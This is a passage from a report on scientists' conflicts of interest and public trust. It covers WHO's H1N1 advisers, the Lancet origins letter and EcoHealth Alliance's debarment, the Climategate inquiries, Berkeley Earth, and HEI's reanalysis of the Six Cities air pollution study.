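| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Consulting for three drug companies until 2007, under $7,000 in total that year |

Airlines lose money when people are afraid to travel, so Thibeault's interest, if it had any effect, gave him a reason to play down the danger. WHO judged that none of the six needed to leave the committee. It had told the other members about these interests during the pandemic, so the committee could allow for them but the public couldn't. WHO later corrected Ferguson's entry after he supplied more information. This is another reason to publish such lists while there is still time to check them.

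Naming everyone in April 2009 would have lowered trust, since Barrios and colleagues found that even a modest consulting fee has that effect. But a published list would at least have shown readers that the consulting fees were small and that ten of the 15 members had nothing to declare, instead of leaving people to guess.

The late release didn't satisfy Flynn. In a statement from the Council of Europe, he said the public had a right to know "from the outset" who was recommending such a drastic step. The Fineberg review agreed and recommended that WHO publish advisers' names and interests when it proposed to appoint them, invite public comment during a probationary period, and appoint an ethics officer. The review also called for clear standards for excluding people and for making exceptions when WHO needed someone's expertise. The Assembly had wanted a stricter rule barring anyone with a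 conflict of interest from sensitive decisions.

WHO's member states commended the review and urged support for all 15 of its recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. WHO set up an emergency committee on COVID-19 in 2020 and published the members' names while they were still serving.

### Trust before and after

Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, had already begun surveying people in Switzerland about bird flu when H1N1 appeared in spring 2009. They questioned the same 602 people again a year later. Trust in seven of the eight institutions they asked about had fallen, most sharply for WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations.

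News about ties between WHO and drug companies had spread just before the second round of the survey, and Bangerter and colleagues thought it might explain why trust in both fell so much. But people had also just seen their government buy vaccine for a disaster that didn't happen, which could have lowered trust without any conflict of interest. Forty-four percent of those asked believed the Swiss government had exaggerated the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu. WHO was still one of the most trusted institutions in the survey.

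The second round ended before WHO published the committee's names, so the survey can't show whether publication restored any trust. *Influence of COVID-19 on trust in routine immunization, health information sources*, a 2023 survey in 23 countries, found average trust in WHO of 6.5 out of 10. It covered different countries, used a different scale and followed a different pandemic, so comparing it with the earlier survey wouldn't show whether trust recovered either.

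The share of people in France with unfavourable attitudes to vaccination rose from 8.5% in 2000 to 38.2% in 2010, according to Science in the net's *Change in attitudes towards vaccination after H1N1 pandemic*. The swine flu campaign may have contributed, but so may other changes during that decade.

Government ministers supported WHO more than the European parliamentarians did. At WHO's annual assembly in May 2010, representatives of France, India and the United States defended its handling of the pandemic. Andy Burnham, then Britain's health secretary, told Parliament that he would not apologise for preparing to protect the public. But ministers had spent public money following WHO's advice, so they had their own reasons to call it sound.

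### The Lancet statement

Critics suspected the flu advisers of exaggerating a danger to help companies that paid them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, virus researchers faced suspicion that they had dismissed a possible danger because it came from research they had helped to fund.

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal The Lancet supporting their colleagues in China. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and declared no competing interests. The South China Morning Post reported in *Jury still out on lab-leak Covid-19 origins, researchers say in Lancet letter* that emails released later showed the zoologist Peter Daszak had led the effort.

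Daszak was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studies how viruses spread from animals to people. EcoHealth Alliance had passed on American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. At least four other signatories were directors, staff or advisers of the nonprofit, according to *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2*, which Suryanarayanan wrote for a campaign group.

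Daszak stood to lose his reputation and his organisation's grants if the virus had escaped from that laboratory. If it had come from wild animals, the pandemic would be a strong argument for giving EcoHealth Alliance more funding. That is a much larger interest than a few thousand dollars in consulting fees, and standard questions about payments from companies would not have revealed it. Readers in 2020 would have taken the statement for the view of 27 disinterested scientists.

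In June 2021, 16 months after the statement appeared, the Lancet published an addendum describing EcoHealth Alliance's funding of researchers in China. The journal also said that Daszak had withdrawn from its task force on the origin of the virus, as Times Higher Education reported in *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021). By then critics were accusing the statement's signatories of stifling the early debate.

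Two weeks later, 24 of the 27 signed a new letter. The Washington Examiner's *Daszak and scientists stand by Lancet letter condemning Wuhan lab 'conspiracy theories'* (2021) noted that the signers still supported their Chinese colleagues but had softened their language about the origin. Some may have come to think the first letter was too confident.

None of this shows where the virus came from, which scientists still dispute. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader in early 2020 put the chance of a laboratory accident at 20%, then lowered it to 5% because of the Lancet statement. If they later learned that Daszak would have organised the same statement whatever the truth was, they should move back towards 20%, but not above it, because a statement he would have organised anyway isn't evidence for either side. They might stop short of 20%, since most of the signatories didn't work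 for EcoHealth Alliance.

### EcoHealth Alliance loses its funding

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspended EcoHealth Alliance from federal funding, and six days later it suspended the organization's president, Peter Daszak. It also proposed to debar both, which would ban them from such funding for a fixed period. HHS's *Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) tied the action against him to his role as president and his leadership of one NIH grant.

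The evidence came largely from the grant's paperwork. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) lists letters between NIH and EcoHealth Alliance, an email to the Wuhan institute, and a 2023 audit by the department's inspector general. The auditors concluded that neither EcoHealth Alliance nor NIH, which awarded the grant, had monitored the money effectively.

EcoHealth Alliance contested the case in July 2024 and proposed a settlement in September, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). HHS amended its case that December and, on 17 January 2025, debarred the organisation and Daszak for five years. EcoHealth Alliance had dismissed him on 6 January, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

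Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reports that the group was debarred for poor oversight of risky virus research and for violating the terms of its grant. An organisation can break those rules whether or not its research caused a pandemic. Disclosing interests in The Lancet wouldn't have revealed the violations, because finding them required the authority to demand emails and reports.

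Politicians still linked Daszak's interest to whether the scientists' statement was honest and where the virus came from. In *Kennedy welcomes debarment of doctor who facilitated gain-of-function research in Wuhan*, from Senator Kennedy's office, the senator accused Daszak of having "rounded up a bunch of epidemiologists to write a fake article". He then described the research in Wuhan and added that "we know how it all turned out", implying that the virus came from a laboratory. Daszak was debarred for mismanaging a grant, which doesn't establish that the statement was dishonest or that the virus came from a laboratory.

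### Virus research and preparedness funding up to 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. It ended federal funding for such work in China and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote stricter rules. The order cited poor oversight as the reason.

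Preparedness work lost support too. NIH ended its network of centres for emerging infectious diseases that June, and NIH leaders later justified turning away from preparedness by citing the failure to prevent the last pandemic. Trump had also ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025. In the order, he complained about WHO's handling of COVID-19, its cost, and the political influence of its member states, but not about drug companies.

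The government's stated reasons for the cuts were mostly about safety, results and politics, rather than scientists profiting from their warnings. The self-interest charge may still have mattered indirectly. After people learned that Daszak had organised a statement clearing laboratories like one he funded, it became easier to argue that virus researchers couldn't be trusted to supervise themselves. But nobody has shown that the cuts would have been smaller if he had declared his interest in February 2020. A declaration wouldn't have fixed EcoHealth Alliance's grant reports or settled where the virus came from.

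## Inquiries and repeated analysis in climate science after 2009

In November 2009, someone copied more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from a server at the University of East Anglia, in England, and put them online. The files belonged to the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), which had only three full-time academics but had built one of the world's main records of global temperature. The story broke weeks before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement, and newspapers soon called it Climategate.

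The leak gave critics a good chance to test the self-interest charge by comparing what the scientists said in public with private messages spanning 13 years. CRU's director, Phil Jones, estimated that the leaked messages were about a tenth of 1% of his output, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). Whoever released them called them a random selection, but the leaker seems likely to have picked the most damaging ones, in which case the rest are probably more routine.

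### What the emails showed

The most quoted email was about a graph for a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. Jones wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which CRU used for periods before there were enough thermometers. After about 1960, some of these estimates fell while thermometers showed warming. The graph left out the later tree-ring figures and continued the line with thermometer readings.

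This matters because trees that failed to register recent warming might also have failed to register warm periods in the Middle Ages. CRU had discussed the problem in its scientific papers, but readers could not learn about the join from the graph or its caption. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, called the graph misleading for that reason, though they did not object to joining records if scientists explain it.

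The emails about sharing data were worse. When Warwick Hughes, an Australian critic, asked for CRU's raw temperature data, Jones asked why he should help someone whose aim was "to try and find something wrong with it". But people who want to find mistakes are the most useful checkers. In 2005 Jones told the American climate scientist Michael Mann that if critics discovered Britain's new freedom of information law, he thought he would delete a file rather than send it to anyone.

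The scientists' private messages about the science matched their public statements fairly well. Keith Briffa, who led CRU's tree-ring work, told colleagues in 2003 that nobody had settled how warm the medieval period was, but that he still leaned towards thinking recent warmth was unprecedented. In a 2006 email about a graph for a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, he worried about how to convey the graph's message without understating the uncertainty. Someone exaggerating for grants would have had little reason to write either email.

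### Three British inquiries

Parliament's Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry. The university commissioned two more, one chaired by the geologist Ron Oxburgh and the other by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant.

| Inquiry | Who appointed it | What it examined | What it cleared | What it criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, March 2010 | Parliament | CRU's openness and honesty, using 58 written submissions and one day of hearings | No case to answer on dishonesty | A culture of withholding data, which the university supported |
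| Oxburgh panel, April 2010 | The university, in consultation with the Royal Society | 11 papers, and interviews with staff | No deliberate malpractice | Poor record-keeping and too little help from statisticians |
| Russell review, July 2010 | The university, which also paid for it | The emails and the scientists' conduct | Honesty and rigour, and advice to the IPCC | The 1999 graph, unhelpful replies to requests, and signs that someone might have deleted emails |

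None of the three inquiries set out to judge whether CRU's conclusions were correct. The Commons committee, short of time before an election, left it to Oxburgh's panel to judge whether CRU's work was sound. But the panel wrote in the University of East Anglia's *Report of the International Panel* that it was assessing integrity, not whether the conclusions were right. The following year, a new Commons committee complained that the panel's purpose seemed to have changed from examining the integrity of the science to examining that of the scientists, according to UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011).

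The University of East Anglia had a conflict of interest, since a finding of fraud would have badly hurt its reputation. Its web page *About the review* calls Russell's findings "wholly independent" and says that nobody on his team had links to CRU or the IPCC. But Geoffrey Boulton, a member of the team, had spent years in the university's school of environmental sciences, which includes CRU. Oxburgh chaired a wind energy company and was president of a carbon capture trade association.

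In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for the sceptical Global Warming Policy Foundation, Montford argued that the inquiries were hurried and their panels unbalanced, and that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest which papers Oxburgh's panel should read. The foundation did not name its donors. Carbon Brief reported in *'Time to move on'* (2011) that the new Commons committee had rejected a related complaint about the choice of papers, because the 11 papers were central to both CRU's work and the criticism of it. Michael Kelly, a Cambridge engineer who sat on Oxburgh's panel, later became a trustee of the foundation, so not everyone on the panel was friendly to climate warnings.

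Russell's team, which the university paid, wrote that university managers had failed to recognise both their legal duties and the risk to the credibility of British climate science. A team paid by a university is more believable when it criticises the university than when it clears it, so it would be reasonable to accept this criticism almost at face value and want more evidence for the rest of the team's findings.

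Russell's work was weakest on the deleted emails. The university's vice-chancellor told the new committee that the emails still existed, but the committee found it unsatisfactory to have only his word for this. It wrote that "a firm conclusion has proved elusive" on whether staff had deleted emails to frustrate requests for information. The deputy information commissioner had earlier indicated that someone might have broken the law, but it was too late to prosecute.

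In the United States, Penn State University held two reviews of Mann, its employee, and cleared him, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Penn State had the same kind of conflict of interest as East Anglia. The Associated Press, which had no such tie, read the emails itself and found that they didn't support claims of faked science.

### Two days of programming

Russell's team did something more persuasive than interviewing people, which was to try the temperature calculation themselves.

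The calculation has to account for weather stations that open and close. Suppose a village averages 15°C and a nearby mountain 5°C, so their combined average is 10°C. If the mountain station closes, the average jumps to 15°C although nothing has warmed. CRU therefore compared each station with its own average for 1961 to 1990. If both places are half a degree above their own averages, the result is half a degree whether or not the mountain station stays open. CRU then averaged these differences within each square of a grid covering the globe, so that regions crowded with stations wouldn't dominate.

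Russell's team downloaded raw readings from two American archives and wrote a program to calculate the global temperature trend, as CRU had done. It took them less than two days and they needed nothing from CRU. They got nearly the same curve whether they used adjusted or unadjusted readings. CRU had adjusted only 298 of the 4,138 stations in its latest version, to correct for changes such as a station moving, and those adjustments made no significant difference to the global trend.

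CRU couldn't have hidden or altered readings that anyone could download elsewhere, which largely refuted the claim that it had manufactured the warming. According to the University of East Anglia's *The Independent Climate Change Email Review*, the team released example code that October so sceptics could check the team's own work.

The exercise also showed how CRU's secrecy had harmed it. Critics had been asking since 2002 which stations it used. CRU had published a list of the stations in its 1986 record, but not of the roughly 1,000 it added later. It released a full list only after a formal request and an appeal. Even with that list, Russell's team could match only 90% of the stations to one of the American archives. The team found that CRU should have published a clear list with each version of its record. Jones admitted to Parliament that he hadn't released all the code and data behind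 every paper, and said that doing so wasn't standard practice. The committee agreed but said the practice had to change.

Russell's exercise was a reanalysis, because it used other people's thermometer readings. The American agencies NASA and NOAA had found similar warming with their own methods, but they used much the same readings. If the thermometers were misleading, all of these groups would be wrong.

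Satellites offer a more independent check because they estimate the temperature of the air from space. John Christy and Roy Spencer, who run one of the two main satellite records at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, are well-known critics of climate warnings. In the 1990s their record showed almost no warming, until other researchers found that they hadn't properly allowed for changes in the satellites' orbits. By 2010 it showed clear warming, which supported CRU's main finding. The warming was somewhat less than thermometers showed, but satellites measure air well above the ground, so the figures don't have to match exactly.

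### The glacier error and the IPCC's reforms

The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It took this claim from the campaign group WWF, and no proper study supported it. The report also repeated a Dutch government agency's mistaken figure that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the true figure is about 26%.

Both errors overstated the danger, as one would expect if the self-interest charge were true. But critics were looking for overstatements, and few people would have searched a report of about 3,000 pages for places where it understated the danger. The Dutch agency later reviewed the report's chapters on regional impacts and found that the main conclusions stood.

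The IPCC handled the glacier error badly. More than a month after newspapers publicised it, its official statement still didn't say whether there had been a mistake.

In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council appointed 12 experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. A UN agency gave the council a $950,000 contract and several governments contributed, so the IPCC's sponsors were again paying. The reviewers did hear from critics, including Christy. They examined how the IPCC works, not whether its science was right, as PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) noted.

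In the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), Shapiro's group concluded that the process had been successful overall, but recommended substantial changes:

- Review editors should make sure that authors deal with serious objections. Drafts of the 2007 report had drawn 90,000 comments, too many for authors to answer carefully.
- Authors should attach a probability only to a well-defined outcome with enough evidence behind it.
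- The chair should serve for only one report, and a new executive committee should include three independent members.
- The IPCC should answer reports of errors quickly, and its leaders should avoid campaigning for policies.
- Everyone responsible for a report should be subject to a strict conflict of interest policy.

The recommendation about probability likely did the most to improve accuracy. Shapiro's group found that the 2007 summary on impacts sometimes assigned "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. Such statements are almost useless to a government deciding how high to build a sea wall.

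Until then, the IPCC had no conflict of interest policy for its leaders or authors. People who contributed to the review had raised concerns about Pachauri's work as an adviser and board member for energy companies. Shapiro's group did not investigate these concerns because its job was to examine procedures.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and procedures for applying it that November (IPCC 2016). In a later statement, the IPCC said the reforms it agreed in June 2012 included further steps to carry out the policy. The amended policy (IPCC 2016) requires authors to declare relevant interests before they start and to update them every year. If a conflict can't be resolved, for example by selling shares or staying out of a discussion, the author normally can't take part. The IPCC can make an exception for someone with a unique contribution, but it must then publish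 the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy treats strong opinions differently from material gains. An author who owns shares in a solar company may have a conflict, while one who has argued for solar power for 20 years has a "bias", which the IPCC should balance by choosing colleagues with other views. Shapiro's group had suggested considering whether authors would be reviewing their own work, but the policy's definition of a conflict doesn't mention this. Its examples of financial interests include research money from private companies but not government grants, the funding that critics like Payne complain about most. The examples aren't meant to be complete, but a climate scientist could easily conclude from them that they needn't disclose a large public grant.

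The IPCC also keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the round of reports ends, so the process mostly screens authors rather than informing readers. It may well keep some conflicted authors out, and it avoids the fall in trust that Barrios and colleagues found when readers learned about a conflict. But readers have to trust the IPCC's judgement, and 13 of the 15 people on the original conflict committee were elected members of the IPCC's executive committee. WHO's reviewers had gone further, asking WHO to publish advisers' names and interests when it proposed to appoint them.

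### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the existing temperature records had serious problems and was openly angry about "hide the decline". In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth started Berkeley Earth, a project to recalculate the temperature record from scratch. Its team included Saul Perlmutter, who won a Nobel Prize in physics the following year, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist sympathetic to some of the critics.

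The Charles Koch foundation gave Berkeley Earth $150,000, about a quarter of the project's first budget of roughly $620,000. Koch's company refines oil, and he had long funded groups that opposed climate regulation. Other money came from a US government laboratory and a climate research fund that Bill Gates supported. The funders therefore wanted different things, or at least had different reputations to protect, which meets the condition in the first section's argument about Exxon and the US Navy.

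Muller's New York Times article *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012) describes his main doubts and what the team did about them.

Earlier groups had used fewer than a fifth of the available temperature stations, partly because they needed long, unbroken records. Critics suspected these groups of choosing stations that showed warming. Berkeley Earth used nearly all the stations, more than 36,000, including many with short records.

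Cities are warmer than the countryside, so a thermometer in a growing town can show warming that has nothing to do with greenhouse gases. In *Influence of Urban Heating on the Global Temperature Land Average* (2013), Wickham, Rohde and colleagues used satellite maps to identify 15,594 stations far from any built-up area. Those stations had warmed about as much since 1950 as the whole set. They estimated the effect of cities at −0.10 ± 0.24°C per century, which is indistinguishable from zero.

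Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter who runs a popular sceptical blog, had organised volunteers to inspect American weather stations. They found many next to car parks, air conditioners and other sources of heat. Berkeley Earth used Watts's ratings to compare the poor stations with the acceptable ones and found no significant difference in how fast they had warmed. If a thermometer has always been beside a car park, it reads too high every year, so the trend is unaffected.

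If a weather station moves from a roof to a cooler airfield, its readings might drop by 1°C overnight. Other groups would estimate the size of the drop and correct for it. Berkeley Earth's program split the record at the move and treated the two parts as separate stations. It still had to align the parts by comparing them with neighbouring stations, which is arguably a form of adjustment. But the program applied the same rules everywhere, so nobody could adjust individual stations in the direction they preferred.

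The repeat analysis found that average land temperature had risen by about 0.9°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, closely matching the earlier results from CRU, NASA and NOAA. About a third of stations showed cooling, which helps explain how critics could keep finding examples that seemed to contradict the average.

Muller's team had no stake in CRU's result, and if anything Muller would have gained more fame by overturning it. But most of the readings the team used were already available to other groups, so its work was closer to a very thorough reanalysis than to an independent replication. It ruled out the suspicion that climate scientists had created the warming through their choices in handling the data. A fault common to thermometers everywhere remained possible, but satellite measurements make that unlikely.

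Berkeley Earth's first results also did not address causes. In 2012 Muller wrote that humans were "almost entirely the cause", because the temperature curve over 250 years closely followed carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions but not solar activity. Curry found that argument much too simple and didn't put her name to it. A matching curve is weaker evidence of a cause than the temperature record is of warming, and other researchers had better evidence about causes, including physical models whose forecasts are discussed later.

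### Who accepted the result

In March 2011, before seeing any results, Watts wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce", even if it proved him wrong. When the team published four draft papers that October, he objected that it had gone to the press before peer review and had analysed 60 years of data when his station ratings were suitable only for the last 30. He added that nobody disputed that the world had warmed, and that the disagreement was over how much and why.

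The complaint about peer review was fair. Ross McKitrick, an economist and critic of CRU, reviewed one of the papers for a journal and recommended against publishing it, and the papers eventually appeared in a new and little-known journal. The complaint about the period was reasonable too, since a station that was badly placed in 2009 might have been fine in 1960. But Watts also co-wrote a study, published that May, which found that bad siting had little effect on the average trend in the United States because it raised the night-time trend and lowered the daytime one by roughly the same amount.

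In July 2012, a day after Muller's article appeared online, Watts released a draft paper claiming that about half of recent American warming was spurious. The draft hadn't corrected for changes in the time of day when observers read their thermometers, a problem that his co-author Stephen McIntyre soon acknowledged.

Some critics did change their minds. Steven Mosher, who had co-written one of the first books about the leaked emails and complained to Parliament about CRU's secrecy, later joined Berkeley Earth and worked on its temperature papers. Muller also changed his mind, but less than the headline suggested. He had warned about carbon dioxide years earlier, and he told the Huffington Post in 2011 that he had never been a sceptic except in the scientific sense. He also stood to gain from the label, because a converted sceptic gets much more attention than a scientist who agreed all along.

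American politicians seem to have changed their views even less. The Republicans who ran the House science committee invited Muller to testify in March 2011, and he told them that his preliminary results matched the earlier records. A week later the House voted 255 to 172 to end the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases. Most members had surely decided before he spoke, and many objected to the cost of regulation, an objection that temperature data could not resolve.

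Climate scientists were more receptive. Berkeley Earth's record is now one of the standard ones, and the IPCC used it in its 2021 report.

### Two polls that seem to disagree

Researchers who polled Americans about the emails came to opposite conclusions.

In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared surveys from late 2008 and around New Year 2010. The share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell from 83% to 74%. In the later survey, 29% had heard about the emails, and about half of those said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists. The loss was concentrated among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values.

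*Trust in Scientists*, by the Stanford Political Psychology Research Group, reports that in June 2010 only 9% of Americans said the emails showed climate scientists shouldn't be trusted, and 13% said the same of the IPCC's reports. About a third remembered hearing of the emails, but 71% of those couldn't recall any details. The group also found that Americans' trust in scientists on the environment changed little over the long term, with 72% trusting them at least moderately in 2006 and 74% in 2020.

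Much of the disagreement comes from who was counted and what they were asked. The 9% is a share of everyone, including the two-thirds who hadn't heard of the emails, while "about half" is a share of those who had. Half of the 29% who had heard of them is around 15% of everyone, which isn't far from 9%. People are also much more willing to say that their trust has gone down a bit than that scientists should not be trusted. Only about 290 people in the New Year survey had heard of the emails, so the "about half" figure could easily be off by 6 percentage points.

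The timing also differed. Leiserowitz and colleagues ran their survey within weeks of the leak, before any inquiry had reported. By June the Commons committee and Oxburgh's panel had both cleared CRU of dishonesty, but few Americans probably followed a British parliamentary committee, so the simplest explanation is that public attention to the story had faded.

The fall from 83% to 74% is harder to dismiss, but the emails may not have caused all of it. Between the two surveys, the economy deteriorated sharply, a new president took office, and Americans' trust in other sources of information about global warming also fell. The Stanford question was about environmental scientists in general, whom people may trust more than climate scientists. The emails probably reduced trust noticeably among people already inclined to distrust climate scientists, and very little among everyone else.

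The self-interest charge did persuade some Americans. In June 2012, 35% of Americans surveyed by Stanford researchers said that scientists who blamed humans for global warming had reached that conclusion dishonestly, for economic or political reasons. A larger share, 49%, thought economic or political motives lay behind the conclusions of scientists who doubted it.

### Experiments on replication and open data

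Polls can't show whether Berkeley Earth or CRU's new openness persuaded anyone, because too many other things could have affected opinion at the same time. Experiments can at least test whether people respond to such news.

In *Replication Crisis = Trust Crisis?* (2020), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme had 484 people read about a study and then about an attempt to repeat it. Participants rated the study as more credible and the researcher as more trustworthy when the attempt succeeded, and lowered both ratings when it failed. The effect was large, with the outcome explaining about 15% of the variation in ratings of the researcher's expertise that other factors didn't account for (partial η² = 0.15). That figure reflects the difference between success and failure, so the benefit of success alone is presumably smaller.

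More worryingly, it made no meaningful difference whether the original researchers or another laboratory had repeated the study. Scientists who repeat their own work may repeat their own mistakes, and they have good reason to want the same answer. If the public reacts the same way to both, Muller's independence made his result better evidence without necessarily making it more convincing. Independence could still matter to a government adviser. John Beddington, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that he had confidence in the temperature records because fundamentally different analyses had reached similar conclusions.

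Open data also seems to increase trust, though less reliably. *Trusting on the Shoulders of Open Giants?* (Song, Markowitz and Taylor, 2022) found that open practices increased trust among both academics and the public. *Open Science and Public Trust in Science* (Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 504 Germans and an experiment with another 588. In both, people trusted research more when scientists shared their data, materials and code, but the experiment's results were inconsistent. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cautions that such findings may not apply to climate scientists, whom people consistently trust less than other scientists.

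Rosman and colleagues also tested whether open data would offset the loss of trust they expected private funding to cause, a question very close to the self-interest charge. They found no evidence that it did.

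## Keeping funders away from findings in air pollution research and security product tests

Even when scientists publish all their data, readers may wonder whether the funder chose what to study or buried an earlier result. A funding firewall is a set of rules that stop whoever pays for research from choosing its staff, methods or published results. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, this kind of control by funders damaged trust more than even a large consulting fee did.

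A complete firewall would keep the payer away from five decisions.

| Decision | What a payer could do with it |
|---|---|
| The question | Ask only about conditions that suit the payer |
| The researchers | Hire people who already agree |
| The data | Hold back awkward figures, or keep outsiders from checking them |
| Publication | Delay or bury a bad result |
| Renewal of the money | Stop paying after a bad result |

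Funding renewal is the hardest to protect, because nobody can make a funder keep paying. Researchers who worry about next year's funding may soften their findings without anyone asking them to.

### Two funders who want different things

The fullest example of separating funders from findings comes from air pollution research, which is outside the four fields. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit founded in Boston in 1980, gets most of its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, and from companies that make cars, trucks and engines. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding from the two sides as typically balanced and also lists smaller sponsors, including ExxonMobil.

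Manufacturers could accuse the EPA of buying evidence for more regulation if it paid for everything, and environmental groups could make the opposite charge if manufacturers did. Berkeley Earth's mix of donors gave it similar protection, but only for one project.

Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) take no direct part in its board of directors or in the two committees that select and review its research, according to the National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches to Data Access* (2002), part of a workshop report. One committee selects and oversees studies and the other reviews the finished reports, so the people who choose a study don't also judge its quality. In 2025 every member of both committees was a university academic, according to the lists in the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). HEI publishes all results and gives outsiders access to the data behind the studies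 it funds, according to its *HEI Data Access Policy* (2025).

### A study that industry wanted to check

HEI's best-known work was a check on two studies that it had not funded. In 1974 the Harvard researchers Ben Ferris and Frank Speizer proposed to follow people in six American cities, some with much dirtier air than others. The government paid for 20 years of research, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies support, added money. According to the National Research Council's *The Scientific Process and the Universe of Data* (2002), researchers picked adults at random, tested their lungs and questioned them every three years, and recorded who died.

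In 1993 the Harvard team found that the death rate was 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, after allowing for age, sex, smoking, occupation and social class. The difference surprised them, because the pollution levels had seemed low. Death rates were higher where fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres wide and can get deep into the lungs, were more concentrated. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data, led by Arden Pope of Brigham Young University, also linked fine particles to deaths. In 1997 the EPA announced new limits on particles, which according to the National Academies were based largely on these two bodies of work.

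Companies objected to the limits and asked for the Six Cities data. Harvard refused, citing its confidentiality agreements with the participants (Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, 2001). Even EPA's head, Carol Browner, asked Harvard to make the studies public. Douglas Dockery, one of the lead researchers, replied that anyone could come and analyse the data but that he would not put it on the web, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Researchers Refuse to Release Data*.

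Dockery had a better reason for withholding his records than Phil Jones had for withholding temperature readings. He had tried cutting each record down to the age, sex, and date and place of death that a checker would need. Using only those details about one man, Dockery searched newspaper obituaries online and quickly identified him. The researchers had also promised state governments that only the research staff would see the death certificates.

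But outsiders can't easily tell a good reason for secrecy from a convenient excuse. Senator Richard Shelby got Congress to pass a law giving the public a right to request data from federally funded research.

### The reanalysis

The Harvard team eventually agreed to open its files to HEI. HEI's president, Daniel Greenbaum, signed an agreement that carried a $250,000 fine for failing to protect personal information, as he recalled in the National Academies' *Principles and Obstacles for Sharing Data from Environmental Health Research* (2016). HEI then held an open international competition to choose a team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and set up a separate committee to review that team's results. The work took two and a half years and cost about $1 million.

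The team first audited the data, checking the computer files against the original records for errors such as mistyping a date of death or losing track of participants in one city. It found that the data were of high quality.

Krewski's team then tested whether the result depended on the Harvard team's statistical choices. If the dirtiest city also had the most smokers, a model that left out smoking would count deaths caused by cigarettes as deaths caused by air pollution. The Harvard team had allowed for smoking, but critics raised other possible causes, including humidity, which the statistician Jerome Sacks suggested. The team tried models that allowed for climate, other pollutants and further social and economic differences, and used methods developed since the Harvard study.

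In July 2000 the team reported that the original findings largely held up. It also found that air pollution was less dangerous for better-educated people, and that sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mostly from burning coal and oil, was linked to deaths too. The sulphur dioxide link made it harder to say how much of the harm came from particles. It was also fairly convenient for carmakers, since power stations produced most of America's sulphur dioxide, but HEI's rules gave carmakers no way to ask for such a result.

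Krewski's team reanalyzed the original data, so they couldn't detect a problem with the people who had been studied. If the residents of the dirtiest city were unhealthy for some reason that nobody had recorded, Krewski's team would have made the same mistake as Dockery's. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes a 2017 study that reached the same main conclusion using records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. That study was closer to a replication because it covered different people, but the researchers were again from Harvard.

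Some technical objections remained after the reanalysis. Lepeule (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, lists several from the statistician Suresh Moolgavkar, including that harm might not rise in a straight line with pollution and that the studies had few observations of very clean air. This matters a lot to a regulator deciding whether fairly clean air should get cleaner. Lepeule extended the Six Cities follow-up to 2009, which added years of cleaner air.

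HEI's representative described other limits of its method at the National Research Council's workshop. The method needs the original researchers to cooperate, and opponents of a regulation can demand a reanalysis mainly to delay the regulation.

### Who accepted the result

The reanalysis made EPA's limits easier to defend, but it can't have persuaded EPA to adopt them, because EPA had announced them three years earlier. The American Cancer Society study remained central to American limits on fine particles, and HEI's 2009 extended analysis of it found a higher risk of death from heart disease than earlier work had, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

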